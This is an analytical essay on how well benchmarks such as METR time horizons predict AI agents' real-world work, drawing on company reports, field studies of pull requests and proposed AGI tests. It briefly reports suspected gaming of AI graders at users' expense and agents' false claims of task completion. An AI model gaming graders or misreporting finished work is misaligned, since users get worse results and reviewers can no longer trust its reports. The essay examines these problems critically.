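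The newsletter Faster, Please! reports in *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of roughly 16 hours, meaning it succeeds at about half of tasks that long. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam says it succeeds at 80% of 4-hour tasks. The odds of success are therefore 4 to 1 on tasks a quarter as long, so k is about 1, which means that doubling a task's length roughly halves the odds. On that curve, the model would complete 94% of one-hour tasks but only 20% of 64-hour tasks. If a company gave it tasks of two working days each, about half would fail.

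In the original paper, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the longest horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR published a new version of its results on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the strongest models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

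METR says in the title of its update that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). To estimate a horizon well, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it completes. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had in early 2026, so its estimated horizon of 12 hours had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it" (quoted in Lee, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, 2026).

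The November version adds much longer tasks, which should help. But paying experts to spend days on each task is expensive, and by January METR (2026) had measured how long people take on only 5 of its 31 long tasks.

The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Advancing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than advancing from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Gary Marcus had called the use of human time a flawed premise in *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025). Fithian's results support him for short tasks but not for the rest, where difficulty for AI rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time.

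Time horizons are still benchmark scores. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of ways its original tasks differ from real ones: a program can score every task, no task involves other agents, resources are rarely scarce, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. The Epoch Capabilities Index predicts time horizons well, but both are based on benchmarks, so this doesn't show that either predicts performance in real work.

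### Agents on a company's own tasks

In *Research acceleration* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated how often agents complete the tasks its researchers give them without help. The estimate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. These figures suggest that agents succeed half the time on tasks of about two hours, whereas METR's tests imply that they do so on tasks that take a work week.

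Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two that the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Task | Agents' success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
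| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

Naam compared such records with forecasts based on benchmarks. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. The benchmark-based forecasts were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

Part of that gap comes from how people measure task length. METR's times come from generally skilled programmers, and Naam notes that a specialist might work up to ten times as fast. A task that METR counts as ten hours could therefore count as one hour at OpenAI. The full tenfold correction would greatly shrink the gaps, to about four and three, though Naam is right that it wouldn't close them.

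He also argues that the task length at which OpenAI's agents reach 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than expected from benchmarks. Yet success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October. Both can be true if agents improved quickly at long tasks but kept failing a minority of short ones. According to iXBT, OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. The figures understate the improvement if researchers gave agents harder work as the models improved, and overstate it if they learned to delegate only what agents do well.

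### Tests built from professional work

Some newer tests use work that people are paid to do. IBTimes UK reports OpenAI's results on several of them for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November. GDPval v2, OpenAI's internal successor to its GDPval test, consists of projects in consulting, finance and design. The new model scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra. On the partial-credit measure of Agents' Last Exam, GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points, although its score covered all 122 tasks and Claude's covered only 113.

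Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, is stricter. A model must find the relevant facts in several documents and meet every requirement, and a serious factual error such as an invented citation scores zero. OpenAI says Astra passed more than twice as often as Claude Fable 5.2. These tasks are closer to a lawyer's work than exam questions are, but each includes a detailed brief, so the model doesn't have to work out what the client needs.

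In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own staff. None of them, including the two that lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Even the highest scores on the index therefore don't guarantee acceptable work. The index may still rank models correctly, since the two leaders could have done better than the other four.

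METR's November update also included tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can easily reward a model for code that passes a test, but not for a good research idea whose value may take months to become clear. Success at coding may therefore be a poor guide to success at work that requires judgement.

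Another METR experiment measured how much agents could improve a real project, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. The volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 steps. METR estimated that people spent about $2,500 worth of work on each further 1% improvement. It then gave each of six models up to $10,000 to improve an already fast version.

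The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 improved the speed by about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 by about 1%, while the apparent gains of the older GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise. Believers in general ability would expect the newer models to do better, but even these were worse value than people at larger budgets. METR calls the budget above which people become better value than an agent the "expenditure horizon", and its estimates ranged from $0 to $3,300.

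### Twice as many code changes

Field studies can show whether AI changes what an organisation produces. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,212 pull requests, or proposed code changes, by 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief asked staff to double their output within a year, measured in merged (accepted) pull requests.

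Developers who adopted AI early were already more productive, so simply comparing them with non-users would have exaggerated AI's effect. He and colleagues instead measured how each developer's output changed after adoption, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. The estimate is based on 451 developers who adopted AI and 113 who never did.

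Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing with use. By April 2026, output per developer had approached twice its earlier level. With strict controls for changes that affected everyone, the estimated effect of AI was smaller, multiplying output by about 1.5. Extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the gain. The additional pull requests were larger than before, so developers hadn't just split the same work into smaller pieces.

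This is strong evidence that AI can increase the amount of code a company produces, but weaker evidence about the value of that code, because a pull request can contain an important feature or one nobody wants. The company had also made pull requests its target, which gave staff a reason to produce more of them. He and colleagues regard the result as an upper bound for the industry, because the company was unusually keen on AI and did not limit its use. Results in the earlier studies they cite range from tasks completed 56% faster to a 19% slowdown among experienced programmers.

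The study provides little evidence on whether higher benchmark scores lead to larger gains. It covers the releases of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and benchmarks suggested that the last two were major advances. But the company's logs don't record which model each developer used, so He and colleagues could not separate the models' effects. A better test would randomly assign models with different scores to similar teams and compare the products the teams finished.

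The strongest evidence for a large effect comes from METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to AI. If so, AI is doing very valuable research work. But METR measured the improvement with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is based on benchmark scores, so the finding can't also show that benchmark gains carry over to other work.

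Anthropic employees with access to the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, far more than the 1.9-fold acceleration. They may have overestimated the effect, or their individual work may have sped up while other parts of research stayed as slow as before. OpenAI expected the second problem, writing in its first *Research acceleration* report (September 2026) that bottlenecks would probably keep overall progress from growing as much as its measures of agents' work.

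### High scores and poor understanding

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with its reasoning preserved and matched Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index, but many of its users were unhappy. Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected reactions in his Substack newsletter, thezvi, concluded that the model had "very high intelligence" but "very low wisdom". He wrote that it could solve extremely hard problems but had great difficulty working out what the user wanted.

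Every, a company of about 30 people, tried the model on its own writing, design and coding. Nobody there who tried it switched back to it, and it tended to stop too early when asked to build a complete program. Other users were enthusiastic. One said it finished a mathematics project that he had worked on with Claude Opus 5.5 for two months. Another rated it equal to the leading Claude models in intelligence but worse in judgement.

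These opinions come from people who chose to comment, so they can't show how often the model misunderstands requests. But they fit a pattern in which a model that excels at clear problems struggles with unclear ones. In September, OpenAI claimed "substantial improvements in understanding user intent" for the original GPT-6 Astra. When it released version 6.2, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company still had work to do on making the models "nice to work with".

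Mowshowitz suspects that the model is good at producing what an AI grader will reward, even when the user wants something else. If so, training could raise the model's scores more than its usefulness, as critics of benchmarks fear. Researchers could check by asking the people who requested the work to rate it without knowing the grader's score.

### Four reasons for a gap

A system can do worse at work than its scores suggest for reasons that have little to do with its intelligence.

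| Explanation | Evidence against the system's intelligence? | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear goals | Only if a capable person would have understood the request or asked about it | Give the same request to skilled people |
| Missing context | Not if a skilled newcomer would fail too | Supply the missing information and try again |
| Slow human review | No | Measure how long finished work waits for approval |
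| Weak self-checking | Yes, if the system had what it needed to find the mistake | Compare its report with the actual result |

Unclear goals are common at work. Lee points out that people may not know what needs doing, may change their aims during a project and may disagree about whether the result is good. Naam raised his 80% figure for OpenAI to 16 minutes to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. He estimates that these problems explain only a small part of the gap between benchmarks and real work.

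Missing context could matter more. An employee may know why a program has a strange feature because she was there when a customer asked for it, but an agent can't know this if nobody wrote it down. A study by He and colleagues found that the increase in pull requests was concentrated in newer codebases and barely present in old ones. Undocumented history is one possible reason, though old code may also be harder for everyone to change.

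Human review limits what the organisation can do rather than what the AI can do. In He and colleagues' study, each reviewer's load doubled, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes later reversed and the rate of fixes after merging both stayed flat, so there was no clear sign that the average change had got worse. But each developer made about twice as many changes, so total reversals still rose. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by people with AI in open-source projects closed without an explicit review.

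*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed AI-assisted changes less often, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared after an adjustment for who contributed the changes, so some contributors may get less review whatever tools they use.

Weak self-checking counts most clearly against the system. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that seemingly finished work could still contain mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct. A person then has to check everything, as with agents' false claims of completion. Weak self-checking can also create the shortage of reviewers, because reviews would take less time if the system reliably listed the faults in its work.

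### Tests without a fixed list of questions

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), AI researcher Andrew Ng proposes testing work directly. In his "Turing-AGI Test", a judge designs several days of work for either an AI system or a skilled professional. Whichever is tested gets a computer with internet access and ordinary software such as a web browser and Zoom. The judge might train the test subject as a call-centre operator, assign calls and give feedback along the way. The AI passes if it does the work as well as the professional.

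The judge doesn't reveal the job in advance, so developers can't easily prepare for it. The test also covers abilities that most benchmarks leave out, such as learning from training and acting on feedback. Ng thinks the test matches the public's idea of AGI. He would welcome a competition in which every system failed, because that result would reduce hype.

But one job is a small sample, and Ng doesn't say how many a system should have to pass. A system that could do 90% of remote jobs as well as a skilled person would still have a 35% chance of passing ten randomly chosen jobs in a row. A judge would need about 30 jobs to reduce that chance to 4%. Each job would take several days, and a professional would have to do the same work for comparison, so the test would be slow and expensive.

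Comparing systems would also be difficult. A system might pass because its job was easier than the others', but if every system faced the same job, developers could prepare for it after the first test. Judges would need a fair way to decide whether the AI had done as well as the person, which is hard to find for work such as design. Because the test covers only work that someone can do remotely, passing it would provide little evidence of physical skills.

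By contrast, Marcus and Miles Brundage name their ten tasks in advance and require a system to succeed at eight. The AGI Society describes the tasks as substantially different from one another. Marcus referred to these criteria when he disputed Jensen Huang's claim that AGI had arrived. The criteria are valuable because a critic has committed himself to a standard that a system could meet.

There are 56 ways to complete at least eight of the ten tasks, so two systems could both pass with different weaknesses. A system could pass despite failing the only two tasks that required a particular ability. Developers can also train for the test, as with any published one. Failure can be hard to interpret too because, as Forrester objected, several of the tasks may demand more than ordinary human ability. If few people could complete eight tasks, a system that completed seven might still have the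 breadth of a typical person.
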